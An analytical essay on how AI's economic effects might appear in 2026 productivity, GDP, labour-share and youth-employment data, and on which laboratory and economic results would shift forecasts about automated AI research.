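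Low AI adoption in 2026 is almost no evidence against the view that AI research will soon be automated, unless the cause also affects AI labs. Liability and licensing rules don't affect experiments there. But if firms hold back because agents make mistakes that nobody can find without a lot of work, the same problem could slow AI research wherever its results are hard to check.

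## When would AI show up in economic statistics?

AI could transform a few laboratories without visibly changing national statistics, which average over everything a country produces. Even a technology that saves many workers a lot of time adds only modestly to national output at first.

### From a faster task to national productivity

Economists often estimate the effect of a new technology by multiplying three numbers:

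productivity gain = share of tasks affected × time saved on those tasks × labour's share of costs

Labour's share of costs matters because AI saves people's time, while firms also pay for buildings, machines and materials. Suppose that over ten years AI comes to help with work that takes up 20% of all working hours, and cuts the time for that work by 30%, saving 6% of all working time. With labour at 53% of costs, productivity rises by 3.2%, or about 0.3 percentage points a year. Output per hour could eventually rise by up to about 6% if firms also bought more equipment for their more productive staff. Even if AI did that 20% of work instantly, the productivity gain would be little more than 10%, because the other 80% would take as long as before.

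Published estimates differ mainly because economists disagree about which inputs to use in their calculations. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, reviews several estimates of AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to labour and capital combined. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year, because most of the tasks it could affect are of low value, hard to automate reliably, or both. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points.

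In August 2026, US workers estimated that generative AI saved them 2.1% of all work hours. Multiplied by labour's 53% share, that implies a gain of 1.1%, already more than the roughly 0.7% Acemoglu estimates for a whole decade. Either his estimate is too low, or workers overstate the savings, as software developers have done, or they don't turn all the saved time into extra output. But a 1.1% gain spread over the nearly four years since ChatGPT's release is only 0.3 points a year, which is easy to miss in figures that often move by more than that for other reasons.

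Automating AI research would be even harder to see in economic statistics. Suppose the leading laboratories employ 10,000 researchers who cost $1 million a year each, for a total of $10 billion, or about 0.03% of the US economy. Even if AI did all their work, the formula would show almost no effect. Statisticians also value research largely by what companies spend on it, so a laboratory that makes twice as many discoveries on the same budget adds no more to measured output. The effects would appear only once other firms used the resulting systems.

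### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a firm takes work that statisticians don't count as output. Economists including Erik Brynjolfsson have argued that measured productivity can therefore dip before it rises, following a J-shaped curve.

Productivity statistics can understate progress while a firm reorganizes around AI, then overstate it afterward. For example, a firm might have 100 employees who each serve 100 customers a year. If it assigns five of them to spend a year redesigning its procedures around AI, it serves 9,500 customers that year instead of 10,000. Its measured productivity falls by 5%, although the five have built something valuable. The next year all 100 return to serving customers, and the new procedures let them serve 10,800. Measured productivity rises by almost 14%, although the real improvement is 8%.

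The J-curve is a good reason to expect a delay of a few years before AI's gains appear in productivity statistics, but it could not hide explosive growth. If firms devoted a steady 2% of their effort to reorganisation, which the statistics don't count as output, measured productivity would be 2% lower than otherwise but would grow at its normal rate after the first year. To hide one percentage point of growth every year for five years, this uncounted work would have to keep rising until it took up 5% of the economy. In the US that is roughly $1.6 trillion a year, about twice what the four largest technology companies plan to invest in 2026.

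It also does little to separate the two views. Someone who expects slow diffusion would predict years of costly reorganisation, and someone with short timelines could cite the same costs to explain why the gains haven't arrived.

### What the US figures show in late 2026

Three US statistics from the third quarter of 2026 look as if they might reflect AI, but each has other plausible explanations.

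The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), then raised the figure to 2.4% on 8 December (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Annual growth has averaged 2.2% since 1947. It has averaged 2.3% since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle, but that improvement began three years before ChatGPT was released. Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, argues that the productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*).

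Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the quarter, the fastest since 2020. But the Bureau first estimated 3.6%, and firms often produce more without adding hours when demand jumps. Over the year, productivity rose 5.0% among nonfinancial corporations and fell slightly in manufacturing. Nonfinancial corporations make up much of the nonfarm business sector, where productivity rose 2.4%, so part of the gap probably comes from how statisticians measure output.

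**Economic growth.** U.S. gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, or just over 1% in three months, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The bureau's first estimate was 3.4%. Growth varies widely from quarter to quarter. A chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows annual rates of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth.

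The data-centre boom contributed to growth, but building AI systems is different from becoming more productive by using them. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment rose at a 37.4% annual rate in the first estimate. Much of that equipment was imported. When a US company imports a $30,000 server, statisticians add $30,000 to investment and subtract the same amount as an import, because the server was made abroad. The economist Menzie Chinn calculated in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that computer and software investment added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. His investment figures exclude the construction of data centres and power stations, which uses American labour.

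Other factors contributed too. Using the first estimate, James Hamilton's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (Econbrowser, 2026) attributed the improvement on the previous quarter mainly to firms adding to their stocks of unsold goods. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) points to military spending on the Iran war and to consumers spending more because their shares had risen. The rise in shares depends partly on optimism about AI, so AI can raise GDP through the stock market before it makes a typical office more efficient. Baker also notes that the building boom takes construction workers and money away from other building, which offsets some of its contribution.

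**Workers' share of income.** Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned from US production. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that workers will probably receive under half of all US income in 2026, which has not happened in any other year since 1929. AI that replaced employees would lower this share, but the decline began decades ago. Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) reports that labour's share in nonfarm businesses fell from 66.2% in 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, after staying mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the fall to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

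The data-centre boom can lower labour's share of income even if AI replaces no workers. Companies that sell scarce chips at high prices earn large profits with few employees, so profits grow faster than pay. Nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose 18.7% over the year to the third quarter, while their labour cost per unit fell 0.8%.

### Jobs in exposed occupations

AI's effects could appear in employment in particular occupations sooner than in national totals, because a firm can stop hiring junior staff long before it has reorganised. Researchers usually compare "exposed" occupations, where generative AI could do or help with many of the tasks, with less exposed ones.

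The best-known evidence of job losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records up to June 2026 from ADP, a company that handles payroll for about one in six US workers. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. This gap is relative, so if employment in the less exposed group had grown by 10%, employment in the exposed group would have fallen by about 11%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of job losses across the economy.

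Several details are consistent with AI being the cause. The gap has widened since the first version of the study a year earlier. It comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. It remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or account for rising interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's data. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call their findings early indicators, not causal estimates.

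Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such damage when they looked at unemployment. They used a monthly government household survey to track graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class enters the job market. They compared these months with the previous four summers, and recent graduates with both older graduates and young people without degrees. Unemployment did not rise significantly in any comparison. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, although this raised the rate by almost two percentage points.

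Both findings can be right. A graduate who fails to find a programming job and works in a shop is missing from ADP's count for exposed occupations, but is not unemployed. AI may therefore be changing which jobs young people get before it changes how many are employed. The survey could also miss a modest rise in unemployment, since a statistically insignificant change doesn't rule one out.

The most serious doubts about AI's role come from studies comparing firms that use it with firms that don't. Karger and colleagues report that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline in early-career employment in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether a firm had adopted generative AI. Banque de France's *Generative AI* describes a sharper fall since late 2022 in permanent contracts for young people in exposed French occupations. But fewer contracts also ended, and total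 employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

US studies also conflict. In a review by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), Johnston and Makridis find that AI exposure was associated with rising employment in data up to 2024, while Tucker finds that early-career hiring in exposed industries fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. The timing of that drop casts doubt on AI as the cause, because few firms had had time to use ChatGPT and some of the trends may have begun before its release.

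AI is probably reducing entry-level hiring in some occupations, though perhaps by less than 19%. This barely favours either view, because slow diffusion would look like gradual change that starts with new entrants, and the first year or two of rapid change could look the same.

### What economists expect if AI progresses quickly

Karger and colleagues ran a survey from October 2025 to February 2026 on how AI progress would affect the economy. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours to complete on average. Most of the invited economists did not take part, and those who did were younger and more often European than the rest, so the researchers reweighted the economists' answers.

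Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people by the end of 2030. The table gives economists' average probabilities and median forecasts.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs AI can do | Half of those that take a person a day | Almost all that take five days | All, better than people |
| Research | Good literature reviews | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of work take months or days |
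| Probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Annual growth in output per hour, 2030 forecast | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Annual growth in output per hour, 2050 forecast | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% |

The 3.3% mainly covers years before the rapid scenario's AI would exist, so the forecasts for 2045–2049 are more informative. By then AI would have been better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks for at least 15 years, yet the median economist expects GDP to grow by only 3.5% a year. Superforecasters expect 4.0% and the AI specialists 5.3%. For comparison, growth averaged 4.06% from 1951 to 1973. Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption as the reason for their caution. Some may also have kept their forecasts close to past growth rates because the survey displayed historical data prominently.

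Labour's share of income has fallen faster than these economists expected. They thought it would fall from 55.5% in 2025 to 52% in 2030 if AI progress was rapid. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure, which may not be directly comparable, was 52.7% by the third quarter of 2026, while productivity growth was still ordinary. A falling labour share is therefore weak evidence of AI progress by itself.

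Karger and colleagues also measured why the forecasts differ. They combined the slow and moderate scenarios and split the variance, a measure of how widely possible outcomes spread, into four parts. For economists' forecasts of GDP growth to 2030, the shares were:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
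| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's effects is thus about 50 times as important as disagreement about AI's progress. The economist Tom Cunningham, however, had argued that forecasters disagree mostly about AI's progress, not its economic effects.

Differences in expected AI progress matter so little here because these economists expect even rapid progress to have modest effects on growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it at least 20%. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% raises expected growth by only 0.13 points. For someone who thought the rapid scenario would bring growth of 20% a year, the same change would raise expected growth by more than two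 points. The finding therefore doesn't settle the dispute with people who expect explosive growth. Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about progress, though probably too little to change the result.

Even strong evidence that AI research was about to be automated would hardly change these economists' growth forecasts, so they can infer little from ordinary growth about whether automation is close.

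### How much should weak productivity data count?

Weak productivity growth in 2026 should be treated as very little evidence against early automation of AI research. Suppose a forecaster thinks productivity growth below 3% this year had a probability of 0.97 if research automation is far off, and 0.93 if it will happen within a few years. The likelihood ratio is 0.96, so a forecaster who gave automation within a few years a 50% chance would lower that to 49%. Weak growth is stronger evidence against the forecast that today's systems would have transformed the economy by now, which neither camp made.

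Weak productivity growth would become informative some years after AI had automated most research. If output per hour were still growing at about 2% five years later, "fast on both" would look very unlikely. By then, though, people would know from the laboratories that research automation had happened, so the productivity figures would be evidence only about its effects.

A surge in productivity would have to be large and sustained to need AI as an explanation. The information technology boom of the late 1990s raised annual total factor productivity growth by about 0.65 percentage points, so an improvement of that size has happened without AI. A strong quarter, or even a strong year, could come from a rebound in demand or a revision to the data.

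Five years of 4% annual growth in output per hour would be much harder to explain, and would leave productivity about 9% above its long-run trend. By the formula for task savings, AI would have to save about 17% of all working time to produce that gain, eight times what workers now report. The case for AI would be stronger if total hours were not falling, since firms that lay off their least productive workers raise average output per hour without any new technology. If AI were the cause, gains should also be largest in the industries that use it most, not only in those that sell chips and build data centres.

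A fall in data-centre spending would help show whether that spending or the use of AI had been raising productivity growth. If productivity growth fell back too, the spending was probably responsible. If fast growth continued for several years in law, insurance and health care, the use of AI would be the more likely cause, and it would be hard to defend a forecast of decades of slow adjustment.

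## Which results would shift opinion most in the next few years?

Results from inside AI companies will probably shift opinion first, because productivity figures arrive late, but they can't settle the whole dispute. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) splits the case for imminent superintelligence into three claims: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world shortly after they arrive. Results from inside AI companies mainly test the first claim. Someone who expects fast research and slow adoption can accept that claim and still reject the third.

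### Ten results and their strength

The table ranks ten possible results by strength, which is a rough likelihood ratio between the case or cases a result favours and the others. The strengths are the author's judgements, and a reasonable person could halve or double most of them.

| Result and date | Favours | Strength (author's judgement) | Main alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, a leading lab keeps up at least twice its old pace for a year while its R&D compute stays flat | Both fast-research cases | 10 | A new training method that needs few experiments |
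| By the end of 2028, AI turns loose briefs into three-month research projects, and reviewers who don't know the author rate most of them as highly as experts' work | Both fast-research cases | 8 | The briefs happened to suit AI |
| US output per hour grows by an average of 4% a year from 2027 to 2029 | Fast on both | 8 | A surge in demand, or layoffs of less productive workers |
| By the end of 2028, a controlled trial inside a lab finds that AI makes researchers at least 4 times as fast | Both fast-research cases | 5 | Managers overrate work that AI has polished |
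| By the end of 2027, outside evaluators find that AI has doubled the pace at a second lab | Both fast-research cases | 4 | The same flawed index exaggerates progress at both labs |
| By the end of 2029, agents complete 99% of everyday online tasks with nobody checking | Fast on both | 4 | Websites have changed to suit agents |
| At the end of 2028, no AI is close to SAR, although nobody has deliberately slowed development | Slow on both | 4 | Fast research is a year or two late, or secret |
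| By the end of 2027, Anthropic's pace falls below 1.3 times its old rate | Slow on both | 3 | Deliberate pacing, or chips moved to customers |
| By the end of 2028, METR's 50% time horizon passes a working month, but algorithms improve no faster than in 2025 | Slow on both | 3 | A shortage of R&D compute |
| By the end of 2028, AI assists 40% of US work hours | Fast on both | 3 | Office software runs AI by default |

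Some of these thresholds already exist. The doubling is close to the policy threshold that Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed, and 1.3x is the bottom of the range that would not have surprised METR. The 40% is more than twice LEAP's median expert forecast for 2030. Nobody seems to have proposed thresholds for the three-month projects or the 99% success rate, so those numbers are the author's too.

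### Results about research

A year of flat R&D compute would be a severe test of whether AI is speeding up research. If R&D compute normally grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's total compute spending does, it would end that year at a quarter of its trend level. By the formula Tadepalli uses, software progress would then run at 54% of its former pace. It could keep its old pace only if researchers became about 3.1 times as productive within the year. Hiring could hardly achieve that, so if the pace held, AI would be the most likely cause.

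It would also test whether compute starts to limit research a little after the pace has doubled, which METR's estimate for Anthropic can't. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling rules out the strongest claims that compute limits research, but leaves this possibility open. He therefore updated strongly towards early automation of AI research but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion.

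The result with flat compute may never come, because companies are unlikely to stop buying chips for research voluntarily. An assessment at a second lab is weaker evidence but much more likely to happen. Suppose the probability of finding that AI has doubled the pace at a second lab is 0.6 if AI is close to automating research and 0.15 if it isn't, while the probabilities for the flat-compute result are 0.1 and 0.01. Someone who starts at 50% should then expect the answer about the second lab to move their belief by an average of 22.5 percentage points, up or down. The answer about flat compute would move it by an average of only 4.5 points, because it will probably be no whichever view is right.

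A second assessment would be more useful if it didn't depend on an index like Anthropic's and if the company published most of the evidence. METR at least had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. If an assessor lacked that right, readers couldn't tell well-supported findings from poorly supported ones.

Long, loosely specified projects test research taste. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, but Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm. If AI systems matched experts on these projects, developers would therefore have overcome that obstacle.

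The projects should require AI to choose the question itself. In their joint essay in Asterisk, both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. AI's mathematical results in 2026 arguably proved them wrong, but people had posed those problems long before, and a computer can check a proof. In most research projects, the researcher has to choose the question, and a computer can't check the answer.

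Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research set a threshold for the controlled trial in advance, writing in the spring that he would radically shorten his timelines if AI really made Anthropic's staff work as if they were four times as fast. A lab could test this by comparing each new model with the previous one and multiplying the gains. If three successive releases each made research 1.6 times as fast, research would be 4.1 times as fast as with the model before them, and the gain over using no AI would be larger.

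The trial's strength is only 5 because faster researchers may still have to wait for chips. A 4x uplift is also well short of AC, where Lifland and colleagues put the coding uplift at 20x.

### Results about reliability and adoption

Good scores at 80% reliability won't add much new evidence. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. But by that May, the best AI could already complete 3.1-hour tasks with 80% success. If that length doubled every 3.6 months, it reached eight hours around October 2026. Passing eight hours in 2027 would show that some forecasts were too slow, which people already know.

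It would be more informative if agents became reliable without supervision. Continued failures at simple tasks would shift opinion less, because both camps thought these might well last until 2029. Success across many kinds of everyday task would favour forecasts of fast adoption, because it would remove one of the main reasons firms have people check agents' work. It would also slightly favour forecasts of fast research, because agents that run experiments overnight need to be just as reliable.

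A jump in AI-assisted hours is weaker evidence, mainly because software companies can cause one without changing anybody's job. If a word processor suggests sentences all day, its users may report that AI assists most of their hours. The strength of this evidence would rise from 3 to perhaps 6 if employers also reported that AI was making decisions without case-by-case review.

Three years of 4% productivity growth would exceed even the 3.2% that economists expect in 2030 if AI progress is rapid. But the absence of such growth by 2029 would be weak evidence against "fast on both", because it is improbable by then even in that scenario. The new systems might not arrive until 2027 or 2028, and firms would need time to use them.

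### Results that would favour slow change

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, a prediction that can be tested. If evaluators returned in late 2027 and found the pace back near its old rate, that would suggest either that a bottleneck had appeared or that the doubling had been temporary. The strength is only 3 because the pace could also fall if a company chose to go slower, or appear to fall if the index stopped registering gains near the top of its scale.

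Narayanan predicts something close to the case where benchmarks rise but research doesn't speed up. In response to Anthropic's graph of how far AI has automated the company's research tasks, he argues that handing tasks to AI is several steps away from faster progress, and further still from an intelligence explosion. He expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, while people keep the essential but hard-to-define work between those tasks. People would therefore remain a bottleneck even if AI did 100% of the specified tasks.

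Narayanan gives software engineering as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship products only moderately faster and still need engineers. He also suspects that labs relying on the same or similar models will come up with similar ideas, which could slow the field while each researcher feels more productive.

Anthropic's graph and the pace of algorithmic progress could together soon test this prediction against its rival. Both are needed because both sides expect the graph to rise. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. If the graph reaches that point and algorithms improve no faster than before, Narayanan will have been right about something that short-timelines forecasters found very unlikely. If algorithms improve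 several times as fast, the remaining human work was not much of a bottleneck.

How well AI performs on labs' internal work also matters. According to Naam, the *AI 2027* scenario implies an 80% time horizon 111 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for its internal work. If labs' own figures stay that far below the scenario's through 2028, long horizons on benchmarks will look much less relevant to research.

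If nothing close to SAR exists at the end of 2028, some forecasters will have been wrong by more than others. Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would find its absence at the end of 2028 surprising but not shocking, provided nobody had slowed development. The ranges behind the AI Futures Project's August forecasts for AC were also very different:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
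|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

If AC had not arrived by April 2030, that would favour Lifland's August forecast over Kokotajlo's by nearly 5 to 1. Lifland's forecast allowed for AC taking decades, so the delay should not count equally against everyone with short timelines.

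Some people would accept a laboratory result and still not expect the economy to change quickly. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. But he also argues that no lab milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work. A breakthrough would change his mind about jobs only if rapid change outside the lab followed.

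### When the labs and the economy disagree

Suppose that by the end of 2029, outside evaluators have confirmed that AI at least doubled the pace of progress at several labs, but US output per hour grew by less than 3% in 2029. The first observation favours fast research and the second favours slow adoption. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Observation | Fast on both | Fast research, slow adoption | Slow on both |
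|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators confirm the acceleration | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Output per hour grows by less than 3% in 2029 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both, if they are independent within each case | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

If each case starts with a probability of one third, dividing each number in the last row by the row's total, 1.30, gives updated probabilities of 31% for "fast on both", 55% for "fast research, slow adoption" and 14% for "slow on both". The confirmed acceleration makes "slow on both" less likely, and the weak productivity figure makes "fast on both" less likely.

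People with other starting points would also shift toward "fast research, slow adoption". A sceptic who began with 10% on "fast on both", 20% on "fast research, slow adoption" and 70% on "slow on both" would end at 13%, 46% and 41% after both observations. An enthusiast who began with 60%, 30% and 10% would end at 51%, 46% and 4%. They would then agree on the probability of "fast research, slow adoption" but still disagree about the other two cases.

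The calculation assumed that, within each case, confirming the acceleration doesn't change the chance of weak productivity, but it might. A confirmed acceleration makes weak productivity more likely if labs speed up research by using chips that would otherwise have served customers, and less likely if faster research brings useful products to market sooner. Both effects matter most under "fast on both", so the next table changes only the number for that case.

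| Assumption | Chance of weak productivity under "fast on both", given the acceleration | Fast on both | Fast research, slow adoption | Slow on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5 | 31% | 55% | 14% |
| Research takes chips from customers | 0.6 | 35% | 52% | 13% |
| Research brings products sooner | 0.4 | 26% | 59% | 15% |

Dependence between the results changes the answer by only a few points here, and the total for the two fast-research cases stays between 85% and 87%. Dependence matters much more when two results support the same conclusion and share a source of error, as two assessments based on the same index would.

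The date of the observations affects the result more than the dependence does. In 2027, the probability of weak productivity would be high in all three cases, perhaps 0.93 under "fast on both" and 0.97 under the other two. The same pair of observations would then leave the two fast-research cases almost level, at 43% and 45%, so a confirmed acceleration would hardly conflict with ordinary productivity growth at that date.

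### Deliberate slowdowns

AI might become capable of automating research but not do so because people decided to slow it down. Anthropic's chief executive has called for companies to pace development, and Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If such a pause happened, their forecast of SAR in 2027 would probably be wrong, but not because they had misjudged the technology.

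This is why their forecasts are conditional. For the August forecast, they assumed that companies would go as fast as technically feasible, and for the November one, they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. These assumptions can lead to different estimates, even though they sound similar.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that companies could reach SAR in 2027 if they went as fast as possible. If they are on course to reach it, she thinks there is a 50% chance that someone slows them down enough to prevent it. If they aren't, a slowdown has only a 10% chance, because fewer people are alarmed. The same beliefs then give three answers:

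| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| Would SAR arrive in 2027 if companies went as fast as possible? | 60% |
| Will SAR arrive in 2027, if no slowdown happens? | 45% |
| Will SAR arrive in 2027? | 30% |

The middle answer is lower than 60% because slowdowns happen mostly when progress is fast. In 30% of her possible futures, SAR arrives and there is no slowdown. In another 36%, there is neither SAR nor a slowdown. SAR therefore arrives in 30 of every 66 futures without a slowdown, or about 45%. Anyone who scored her 60% forecast only in those futures would conclude she had been overconfident.

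A fair scorer would therefore also ask each forecaster for the middle number, and would leave the conditional forecast unscored if a slowdown happened. The scorer would have to define a slowdown in advance, since otherwise a forecaster could blame any miss on a new regulation. A slowdown could be defined as a law or public agreement at least halving the growth of the leading labs' R&D compute for six months. A chip shortage or a loss of investors' confidence should not count, because people who expect slow progress have such bottlenecks in mind, and a miss caused by one is evidence for their view.

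Even a moderate limit on computing power could make progress look slow. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. It supports this with a similar, roughly linear relation between log training compute and log time horizon in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. If the model is right and horizons now double every 3.6 months, halving compute growth would lengthen the doubling time to 7.2 months. The 50% horizon would then reach a working year in spring 2030 instead of mid-2028. Someone who looked only at time horizons might mistake this slowdown for a technical barrier.

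Government limits on R&D compute could also show how AI progress changes when that compute stays flat, a test companies would never run voluntarily. Tadepalli argues that his explanation favours such limits. If he is right, progress should slow sharply under them. If it continued at nearly the same pace, AI labour would be contributing more than he thinks.

Rules on the use of AI, such as a ban on letting it prescribe medicine, would slow adoption but give little evidence about research. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* treats inertia within firms, however, as possible evidence against rapid progress. If firms are free to use AI but can't fit it into their work, the AI may not be very flexible.

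### Secrecy

A company that automated its research might not announce it. Anthropic's progress has already looked slower from outside than from inside, because some of the best evidence of a lasting speedup came from models it had not released.

When AI labs are secretive, a lack of public evidence is a weaker reason to doubt that research automation has arrived. Suppose that if it arrives by 2028, the public has an 80% chance of seeing good evidence of it when labs are open and a 40% chance when they are secretive. Suppose also that if it doesn't arrive, misleading evidence appears 10% of the time. Someone who starts with a 50% belief that it will arrive by 2028 and then sees no evidence should drop to 18% if labs are open, but only to 40% if they are secretive.

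People with short timelines can always say that the breakthrough is hidden, but this excuse gets weaker with time. A lab could hide a new system for months, but if automated research sped up progress several times over, the lab's released models should eventually pull far ahead of its rivals' unless it withheld them at great cost. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to discount six months without visible acceleration, but not three years.

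Both camps agreed in Asterisk that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one. Anthropic expects its published measurements to shift if companies agree to pace development, so a reader would need to know about any such agreement before attributing a change in them to technical causes. If outside evaluators working inside the leading labs found no speedup at any of them while no agreement was in force, that would be much stronger evidence for slow progress than an absence of news.
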